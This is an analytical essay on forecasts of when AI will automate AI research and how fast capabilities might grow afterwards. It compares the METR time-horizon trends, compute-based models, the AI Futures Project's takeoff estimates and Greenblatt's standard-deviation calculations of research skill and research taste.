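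Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030. He moved his personal median to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and for training data shortages, which the model leaves out. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

### A model with eight parameters

Kwa's own model has 8 parameters instead of 33 and doesn't use time horizons. It predicts the share of AI research tasks, f, that AI can do:

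f = 1 / (1 + (E₅₀ / effective compute)^v)

E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly the share rises from there. Raising that share from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times the effective compute. Human researchers do the remaining tasks, so automating 90% of the work lets the same staff do ten times as much. The extra labour speeds up software improvements, which raise effective compute and allow AI to automate more tasks. Compute also limits research, and software improvements get harder to find.

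A simplified calculation shows where the date comes from. Kwa assumes that AI could do 25% to 50% of the work in January 2026. With a middling value of v, going from the middle of that range to 99% takes about 6.3 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute. He puts growth in effective compute at 13-fold a year, or 1.1 OOMs, from a fivefold gain in software and a 2.6-fold gain in compute. At that rate, AI would reach 99% in 5.7 years, in the autumn of 2031. The extremes of his range for v give 2029 and 2034. In the full model, where the growth rate varies, the median is 2032.

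Several of Kwa's assumptions make his forecast date later, including that AI never reaches 100% automation and that better research taste (skill at choosing directions and experiments) brings no separate gain. He still concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. But his parameters are educated guesses from about 15 hours of work, and he doubts that anyone can test the model against past data, because AI did little AI research before 2025.

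### If compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tie the horizon more tightly to compute. They assume that it depends on effective compute and that experiments, which also consume compute, are what limit better algorithms. Compute and horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Together these premises imply

growth rate of horizon = c × growth rate of compute

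with c constant, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. Adding human researchers to the model barely changes this, because horizon growth then falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

The researchers checked one implication on two families of released models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each trained with a fixed recipe. The logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, at the same slope in both families. This roughly held over four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top, though the researchers estimated most of these horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them. The slope was 0.454, so ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8, or 1.5 doublings.

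OpenAI's spending projections imply that compute will grow more slowly after about 2028. This slowdown delays the model's forecast of a one-month time horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033. At 80% success, the delay is seven years because more of the doublings fall in the slow period. These forecasts start from the older trend, in which the horizon doubled every seven months. If the horizon instead doubles every four months from 16 hours in spring 2026, it would reach one month at 50% success in mid-2027, before the slowdown begins.

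### The forecasts of November 2026

Whitfill and colleagues' model rules out a feedback loop in which AI improves its own software without more compute. On 5 November 2026, METR published evidence that such a loop may have started. Four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). They were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

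The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts within weeks. In the update, which Zvi quotes in *Quickly, There's No Time*, all of the group's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher, a system that can do every part of AI research, to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Lifland's previous median was about 2030. The forecasters give a 35% to 65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Zvi, a blogger who also expects rapid progress, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

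The METR findings were the biggest reason for the change, and outsiders can't check them. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Some of the remaining evidence is weak, such as the claim by users of Anthropic's best internal model that it made them 12 times as productive, which comes from interviews and informal Slack polls.

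The acceleration is also hard to reconcile with Kwa's model. In the middle of his parameter range, doubling the pace of software research takes about 30 times as much labour, which would mean that AI already does 97% of the work. The simplified calculation above doesn't reach that level until 2030. Either automation is years ahead of his path, extra labour helps more than he assumed, or AI has contributed less than METR estimates.

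Data from two other companies point towards later dates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared METR's trend with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work, and found much shorter horizons there than on METR's tasks. At 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. Staff may hand over messier work as models improve, which would hold the measured horizon down. But an automated coder has to do this kind of work, so Naam's figures are a good reason not to treat METR's trend as a direct measure of progress towards one.

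### Time horizons in standard deviations

The human-calibrated method can also use METR's data, given an estimate of how many SDs of human skill correspond to each doubling of the time horizon. In a reply to a reader of his post on effective compute, Greenblatt offered a "wild guess" of 0.7 SDs per doubling among software engineers. The next table applies this guess to three doubling times, assuming effective compute grows by 1.2 OOMs a year.

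| Doubling time | Doublings a year | SDs a year | SDs per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 4 months | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 89 days | 4.1 | 2.9 | 2.4 |

The lower rows probably overstate the slope per OOM, since whatever sped up the doublings may also have made effective compute grow faster. The two model families of Whitfill and colleagues don't have that problem, because each has a fixed recipe. At 1.5 doublings per OOM, Greenblatt's guess gives about 1.05 SDs per OOM, which is close to his estimates from exams and programming contests.

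ErnestScribbler's reanalysis allows a rough check on the guess. An error as large as the typical difference between people's completion times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. If that difference is one SD, a doubling is worth about 0.8 SDs. But this SD measures differences in speed, and someone who finishes a given task 2.3 times as fast can't necessarily complete tasks that are 2.3 times as long.

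To get a date, the forecaster also needs a starting position. Greenblatt has suggested that the median employee of an AI company might be 1.5 SDs above the median of a field of two million, and the best few researchers 4.5 SDs above it. If AI matched the field's median at the start of 2026 and improved by 1.2 SDs a year, it would match the median employee in spring 2027 and the best few researchers in autumn 2029. At 2.1 SDs a year, it would do so in autumn 2026 and early 2028. These dates are close to the AI Futures Project's, but they depend on the assumed start rather than on a 130-year horizon. If AI started one SD lower, each date would be six to ten months later.

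Greenblatt doubted in 2025 that the conversion meant much, because he thought AI systems were far worse than mediocre professionals and had such a different mix of skills that they were effectively outside the human range. The first claim now looks wrong for self-contained programming, where the best systems complete half of the tasks that take a professional two working days. METR's and Naam's findings suggest that these systems may still be below a competent professional on messy projects and on work that needs judgement. Their mix of skills therefore remains uneven, and a single z-score for "software engineering" would average over tasks on which the same system is far above the median engineer and others on which it is far below.

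METR could replace the guess with a measurement by estimating a 50% horizon for each person in its sample, with failed attempts included, and reporting how those horizons vary. Each person would need to attempt many tasks of different lengths, which is expensive when the tasks take days.

### How past forecasts have fared

Compute-based forecasts have mostly predicted dates that were too late, because their inputs grew faster than expected. With his preferred settings, Davidson's 2023 framework gave 2040 as the date for AI that could do all cognitive work. Updating it with progress since then in compute and algorithms gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. It is not yet known whether the framework's compute threshold for such AI was right.

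*AI 2027* at first erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025 in February 2026 and found that progress had run at about two thirds of the expected pace, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). At that rate, an event that the scenario placed 24 months after publication would take 36. By November, the group judged that AI was speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. The two grades measure different things, so the second doesn't cancel the first, but they show how far one year's evidence can move such a forecast.

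Several forecasters who expected a slowdown, or only a modest speed-up, have done badly so far. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of compute. Growth then accelerated, an outcome Kokotajlo had given a chance of about 4%. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, which was much too low if METR's estimate for Anthropic is right. A dozen METR staff did better in an informal poll, giving an average chance of 68% that the 50% horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026.

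Experts surveyed in 2023 gave much later dates than the trend models. The median answer among AI academics was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task, but 2116 for the automation of all human occupations. The answers also depended heavily on whether the survey gave a year and asked for the probability of reaching a milestone by then, or gave a probability and asked for the year. Dates this sensitive to wording are weak evidence against the trend models, and an automated coder could arrive decades before either milestone.

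No one appears to have publicly scored a forecast that uses an SD trend to choose the date. The reader who fitted the virology trend extended it to predict an AI 6 SDs above the average expert in around 2030. The current test can't show whether that prediction is right, because models have already outscored every expert who took it.

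## Takeoff forecasts: progress after AI research is automated

An AI system that has just automated AI research is, almost by definition, about as good at it as the best human researchers. Existing benchmarks provide little help in estimating how much AI will improve after that, because people have to write and grade the questions, and most benchmarks saturate at or below roughly the level of a good expert.

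*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* joins many benchmarks into one scale, which postpones the problem as long as people keep writing harder tests. The tests also leave out much of the work that matters here. The clearest signs of faster progress come from programming and mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer, and Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Choosing which experiment to run is one such task, since it may take months of further research to find out whether the choice was good.

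Several forecasters therefore measure AI progress against differences in skill between human researchers. They estimate how much more a top researcher achieves than a median one, and how much more effective compute AI needs to improve from the median level to the top level. They then assume that both relationships continue above the level of the best human.

### Six orders of magnitude in a year

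In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt counts AI research at a company as fully automated once the company could remove all but five or ten people from the research and slow it by less than 5%. His median guess is that effective compute then grows by 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) in the first year, if the company goes as fast as it can. That is five years of progress at the usual 1.2 OOMs a year.

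All of this growth comes from better software, and the company can use it to run more copies of the AI, faster copies or smarter ones. Greenblatt picks a split that he speculates is achievable. Each OOM brings 3 times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and 1.2 SDs of skill. Over 6 OOMs these add up to:

copies: 3^6 ≈ 730 times as many

speed: 1.25^6 ≈ 3.8 times as fast

skill: 6 × 1.2 = 7.2 SDs

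He starts from a company running 20,000 copies, each about as good as the tenth-best AI researcher in the world and working 50 times as fast as a person. He gets the 50 by multiplying four factors and rounding down from 60: working round the clock (3 times), thinking faster (5 times), coordinating better (2 times) and matching computation to each task (2 times).

| | At full automation | A year later |
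|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Speed, compared with a person | 50 times | 200 times |
| Equivalent number of human workers | 1 million | 4 billion |
| Skill at AI research, compared with the best human | 0.5 SDs below | 6.7 SDs above |
| Skill at other research, compared with the best human | 1 SD below | 6.2 SDs above |

Greenblatt rounds the growth in copies up to a thousandfold and the final skill level down to about 6 SDs above the human range. In a field of two million people, that is roughly 11 SDs above the median, well past the 7 to 9 SDs he thinks is the limit of human variation. He gives about a 50% chance that such a workforce could transform technology within a year as much as an extreme form of atomically precise manufacturing would.

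Greenblatt puts "huge error bars" on the slope of 1.2 SDs per OOM. The slope describes gains from better algorithms after AI research is automated, but his main evidence is the exam and contest results of models that people built, partly by using more compute. GPT-4 gained roughly 1 SD over GPT-3.5 but cost about twenty times as much per token, so the same money would run fewer copies. Greenblatt also expects the slope to move closer to the steeper ones in his brain-size comparison once AI is well above the human range.

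The next table shows skill at AI research recalculated with other slopes. A slope of 0.8 is the low end of his exam estimate, and 3 is typical of the estimates from Go and brain size. The middle column shows the results if there is half as much progress in the first year.

| Slope (SDs per OOM) | SDs above the best human after 3 OOMs | SDs above the best human after 6 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.9 | 4.3 |
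| 1.2 | 3.1 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 17.5 |

In the mildest case, AI ends up about as far beyond the best researcher as the best researcher is beyond the one ranked 2,700th in the field. In the most extreme case, AI's lead over the best researcher is more than three times the gap between the median professional and the best, and it's hard to say what a lead that large would mean.

### Counting gaps between median and best

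Greenblatt also describes a method that doesn't use effective compute. The forecaster measures how long AI takes to go from the level of the median employee at an AI company to that of the best few researchers, and uses the skill gap between them as the unit of progress. Suppose AI takes two years to cross this gap at the usual pace, and the first year after automation brings five years of progress at that pace. AI then advances by another 5/2 = 2.5 gaps. If the median employee is at +1.5 SDs and the best few researchers are at +4.5, each gap is 3 SDs, so AI gains 7.5 SDs that year.

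That is close to the 7.2 SDs from the first method, but the agreement isn't independent evidence. The two-year figure is an illustration rather than a measurement, and it happens to imply almost the same slope as the first method. Two years of usual progress is 2.4 OOMs, so 3 SDs over that period is 1.25 SDs per OOM.

The method is easy to get wrong because AI will probably speed up research before fully automating it. In another of Greenblatt's examples, AI reaches the level of the median employee at the start of 2027 and fully automates research at the start of 2028, with progress during 2027 averaging three times the usual pace. Crossing that gap therefore takes one calendar year but three years' worth of progress at the usual pace. Five more years' worth of progress would cross 5/3 ≈ 1.7 such gaps, or 5 SDs. A forecaster who used the calendar year would count five gaps, or 15 SDs.

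Forecasters can't apply this method until AI has crossed most of the gap. Its advantage is that they don't have to use SDs. They could instead track a measure such as how much compute a researcher needs to find a given algorithmic improvement, as long as the trend looks smooth within the human range.

It also suggests that early automation and fast takeoff go together. If AI research is automated soon, AI must have improved quickly just beforehand, and extending that trend gives a fast takeoff. Kokotajlo isn't sure of this, because late automation could also lead to a fast takeoff. Companies will have far more compute by then, and the first methods that work may use it so inefficiently that there is a lot of room for improvement.

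### Research taste

The AI Futures Model goes a step further than Greenblatt and converts SDs of skill into a rate of progress. Once AI can do all the coding, extra coders help less and less, because the company has a limited supply of compute for experiments. How much faster research would go with unlimited coding labour is itself very uncertain, and the model's 90% interval runs from 2 to about 200 times. Further gains come mainly from research taste, which includes skill at learning from experiments as well as choosing them. The central relationships are:

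research effort = taste × experiment throughput

AI skill (SDs above the median researcher) = constant + slope × log10(effective compute)

taste = 3.7^(skill / 3.1)

Experiment throughput depends on coding labour and compute. Taste is how much progress a researcher gets out of the same experiments, relative to the median researcher. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 SDs above the median, has a taste of 3.7, so each SD multiplies taste by 3.7^(1/3.1), or about 1.5.

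In the model, AI replaces the researchers it outperforms, and the company's research taste is the average over everyone left. The first gains are small because AI replaces the weakest researchers first. An average may also give too little weight to the few best researchers, who set directions for everyone else. The modellers accept this criticism and had meant to change the formula.

These numbers are based mostly on people's opinions. For *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) asked eight current and former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there instead of the median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, of which taste accounted for a factor of 3.25.

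A later survey with 12 responses gives some evidence on whether value rises exponentially with skill. If it does, each SD of skill should bring the same proportional gain near the top as lower down. For a company of 1,000 researchers, the answers implied that the gain per SD between the 90th percentile and the top was 1.01 times the gain per SD between the median and the top. For a company of 100, the ratio was 0.95. Both ratios are close to the 1 that an exponential curve would give, though the modellers advise treating the survey with great caution.

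They estimated the slope from how quickly AI systems had moved through the human range on various metrics. This is the same kind of evidence as Greenblatt's and has the same weaknesses. Applying it here also assumes that research taste improves about as fast as the skills those metrics measure.

### When progress feeds on itself

Better taste speeds up software research, better software raises effective compute, and more effective compute improves taste. Whether this loop accelerates depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. The model describes software progress as:

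growth rate of software efficiency = research effort / (software efficiency)^β

Here β measures how much harder research gets as software improves. To isolate taste, hold compute and coding labour fixed. Research effort then rises only with taste, and effective compute rises only with software efficiency. If each doubling of effective compute brings m doublings of taste, research effort is proportional to (software efficiency)^m, so

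growth rate ∝ (software efficiency)^(m − β)

Growth speeds up when m is greater than β and slows down when m is smaller. The AI Futures Project calls the first case a taste-only singularity. The forecaster can work out m from the slope in SDs per OOM, because one doubling of effective compute is 0.30 OOMs and one SD is worth log2(1.5) ≈ 0.61 doublings of taste:

m = slope × 0.30 × 0.61

Greenblatt's 1.2 SDs per OOM gives m ≈ 0.22. The AI Futures Project's median values in December 2025 were 0.248 for m (about 1.35 SDs per OOM) and 0.315 for β. Both estimates of m are below β, so taste alone would not sustain acceleration.

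The same formulas give the time each doubling of taste takes. A doubling requires 1/m doublings of software efficiency, each slightly slower or faster than the last, so

length of one doubling / length of the previous one = 2^(β/m − 1)

With the December medians, the ratio is about 1.2, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the one before. The next table keeps β at 0.315 and varies the slope. The last column shows how long taste would take to improve sixteenfold if the first doubling took six months.

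| Slope (SDs per OOM) | m | Length of each doubling, relative to the previous one | Time for four doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.15 | 2.2 | 9.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.22 | 1.35 | 3.3 years |
| 1.35 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 2.7 years |
| 1.7 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 2.0 years |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 1.4 years |

The dividing line is at about 1.7 SDs per OOM. The exam and contest estimates of about 1 fall below it, while the estimates of 2 to 6 from Go and brain size fall above it. The takeoff forecast therefore depends heavily on the human-calibrated slope, even though that slope is only a rough estimate. Slopes just below and above the line, such as 1.6 and 1.8, give nearly the same first few doublings. A low slope changes the forecast much more, and the table understates the slowdown because the first doubling would also take longer than six months.

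In practice, companies will keep adding compute and improving their automated coders, so progress can accelerate even if taste alone wouldn't accelerate it.

### What the model predicts

With Lifland's settings, taste alone sustained acceleration in 38% of the model's runs in December 2025. In 17% of runs, the acceleration was at least as strong as in the earlier *AI 2027* forecast, where each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

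The model gave a 26% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three years. Its definition of superintelligence is also based on the human range. The AI must be twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland raised the two chances to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, partly because the model doesn't account for AI designing and manufacturing better chips.

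The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) changed the model to account for the time a company needs to train a new system before it benefits from a better algorithm, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Early results from a research-taste evaluation by P-Zero Research also led Lifland to raise his slope by about a tenth and the top researcher's taste from 3.7 to 4, which favors faster takeoffs.

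Those seemingly small adjustments matter because m is proportional to the slope and to the logarithm of the top researcher's taste. If β is still 0.315 and the December value of m reflects Lifland's old settings, his new ones raise m to about 0.29, and each doubling takes 7% longer than the last instead of 20%. Kokotajlo's slope is about 40% higher than Lifland's old one. With the same β, it gives an m of about 0.38, so each doubling would take 11% less time than the one before. The two colleagues can therefore agree on the structure of the model but disagree about whether successive doublings take more or less time.

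According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, the preliminary P-Zero results put Claude Opus 5 on a par with "expert humans" at research taste. If that holds up, AI may become a superhuman researcher soon after it can do all the coding. However, P-Zero used verifiable tasks, and models may do worse at choosing research directions when the payoff takes longer to judge.

### Davidson's gap in effective compute

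Other forecasts measure the capability gap without using human SDs. Davidson starts from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, enough to add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output, and estimates how much additional effective compute developers need to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks. His best guess is 4 OOMs, though he finds anything from 1 to 8 plausible. Evidence from machine learning and biology only weakly informs that guess.

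Davidson then estimates how fast developers would cross the gap. If people did all the research, effective compute would grow by 0.7 OOMs a year at first, then by 0.4 once no more of the world's chips could go into the largest training run. At an average of 0.5, crossing 4 OOMs takes eight years. A more detailed model with additional bottlenecks raises this to twelve years, and letting AI automate more research as it improves cuts it to five. When he varied all the inputs at once, the median was about three years, with an 80% range of 0.8 to 12.5.

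The reduction from twelve years to five due to automation comes from a standard economic model of how automating some tasks speeds up the rest. The model doesn't require an estimate of how much skill above the human range is worth, because Davidson's takeoff ends at about the point where Greenblatt's begins. Davidson gives only a short argument about the period after that. He expects superintelligence within a year, because AI that matches human professionals would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold, and software efficiency already doubles about once a year.

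### *AI 2027*, milestone by milestone

Kokotajlo and Lifland split the takeoff into stages. For each, they estimate how long human researchers would need without AI help or additional training compute, and how much AI would speed up the work at the start and end of the stage.

| Stage | Time with human researchers only (80% interval) | Speed-up from AI, start to end | Resulting calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
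| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 to 25 times | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 times | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 times | 0.16 years |

The 4-year estimate excludes a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. In the second stage, research speeds up by an average factor of about 64, so work that would take human researchers 19 years takes 0.3 years. The whole progression takes a median of about a year.

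The 19 years come from assuming diminishing returns, with each equal gain in skill multiplying the total research effort by the same factor. Suppose it takes ten years of research effort to build AI as good as the median researcher at a leading company, and five more to match the best. The total effort has then grown by a factor of 15/10 = 1.5. Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superintelligent AI researcher as two more such gaps above the best human, so the total must grow by another factor of 1.5² = 2.25, from 15 years to about 34, which is 19 more. If going from median to best takes ten years instead of five, the same calculation gives 60 years.

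The speed-ups depend just as much on how they are estimated. For the superhuman AI researcher, adding up the separate ways that AI could help gave a speed-up of 417 times, which the forecasters thought was too high. They also started from a survey-based estimate that staff working 30 times as fast, with the same compute, would make progress about 7 times as fast. Allowing for more copies, better researchers and less diversity raised this to 26, and they settled on 25. The next figure, 250, again depends on the human range, because two more gaps in taste, each worth a factor of 3.25, multiply 25 by about 10. The method doesn't use standard deviations, but above the best human it still extrapolates from the difference between median and top researchers.

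### The dispute over returns to research

*AI 2027* measures diminishing returns with r, the number of times the value of AI labour doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Each doubling in value then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates if r is above 1. The AI Futures Model uses the ratio m/β for the same purpose, with a December median of about 0.8.

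Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates r from past gains in software efficiency and the research effort behind them, adjusting for limited compute and for AI that gets smarter over time. The estimates range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. At the median, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 11% less time than the last. Forethought expects progress to jump initially to between 2 and 32 times its 2020–2024 pace, and puts the chance that it then accelerates at about 60%.

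Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures implied an r of about 4 in their median case. They argue that past efficiency gains understate the value of research. Analysts usually measure how much less compute a new algorithm needs to match an old result. They could also measure how much more compute the old algorithm would need to match a new result, which could be an enormous or even infinite amount. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare this to chess, where Magnus Carlsen wouldn't catch up with the best programs even if he studied for billions of years. Davidson doubles his estimate of r to allow for such gains, but they think that is too little.

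The argument is sound within its scope, but it doesn't give a number, and the AI Futures Project has since revised its estimates substantially in the opposite direction. Most of the change came from its estimate of how quickly taste improves, which it now bases on AI's past progress through the human range.

A forecast also has to account for limits on how much software can improve. Epoch AI's GATE model caps further gains in software efficiency at 10,000-fold (4 OOMs) by default, which would stop Greenblatt's 6 OOMs of progress at 4. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider this cap far too low, and Davidson's 2023 model sets the limit at 12 OOMs.

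Kwa's simple model for METR does not require superhuman taste or full automation. In most of its runs, software efficiency rises by 3 to 7 OOMs by 2035. At 1.2 SDs per OOM, AI would gain 3.6 to 8.4 SDs of skill over several years. So even under Kwa's cautious assumptions, AI could become as skilled as in Greenblatt's forecast, but later.

### Nine standard deviations above the median

The AI Futures Model places the best human researcher 3.1 SDs above the median and defines a superintelligent AI researcher as two more gaps of that size above the best human, or about 9.3 SDs above the median. Its taste formula multiplies skill at getting progress out of experiments by 3.7 for each gap, which makes the superintelligent AI researcher 3.7³ ≈ 50 times as good as the median. One reader who had gone through the model with its developers had no idea whether somebody 9 SDs above the median could find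 research ideas 50 times as good.

Nobody else can know either, because under a bell curve only about one person in 10^19 would be that far above the median, so no such researcher has ever lived. A different curve through the same human data would give a very different answer. For example, a straight line from a taste of 1 at the median to 3.7 at 3.1 SDs above it reaches only about 9 at this point.

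The modellers reply that their curve is only approximately exponential. They build in a limit on taste, so it grows more slowly than an exponential at high levels, and the 12 survey responses suggest that an exponential fits well around the human range. This is a fair defence of the curve up to the level of the best human, but the objection still applies above that level, where the modellers had to guess the limit and the survey provides no evidence.

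Greenblatt's forecast shows how much depends on the curve. The next table converts the gains from 6 orders of magnitude into taste, assuming each standard deviation keeps multiplying taste by about 1.5.

| Slope (SDs per OOM) | SDs gained over 6 OOMs | Improvement in research taste |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.8 | 8-fold |
| 1.2 | 7.2 | 21-fold |
| 3 | 18 | 2,000-fold |

Kokotajlo and Lifland believe that AI at the limits of intelligence could be at least 1,000 times as productive as the best humans by choosing better experiments. They argue that this skill, or research taste, varies a great deal between good and great researchers with no sign of levelling off, and that it would be a coincidence if the best person alive were exactly at the limit. They suggest that a thousand or a million Earths would contain somebody with about ten times the taste of today's best researcher.

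The point about coincidence is reasonable, but the tenfold figure doesn't follow from a bell curve. Across a million Earths, each with two million people in the field, the best person would be about 2.2 SDs better than today's best. If each SD multiplies taste by 1.5, that person would have only about two and a half times the taste of today's best. A tenfold difference would require either that talent has a heavier tail than a bell curve or that each SD multiplies taste by more at the top.

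*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that SDs, like the steps on other test scales, need not be equal amounts of ability. The AI Futures Model partly avoids this problem because its SDs matter only through their effect on research. If the skill scale were stretched within the human range, the modellers could refit the taste curve and get the same predictions for human-level researchers, but they would have no data to refit it to above the level of the best human.

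Another reader objected to treating taste as a general talent. Researchers acquire it by seeing how experiments turn out, and it becomes outdated as the field moves to larger models and new kinds of data. An AI system could learn from every textbook and expert interview, but that would be a one-off gain. After that, its taste could improve only as fast as it ran experiments or learned to get more out of each one. Compute limits the number of experiments, so each OOM of effective compute might improve taste less once AI had learned what people could teach it.
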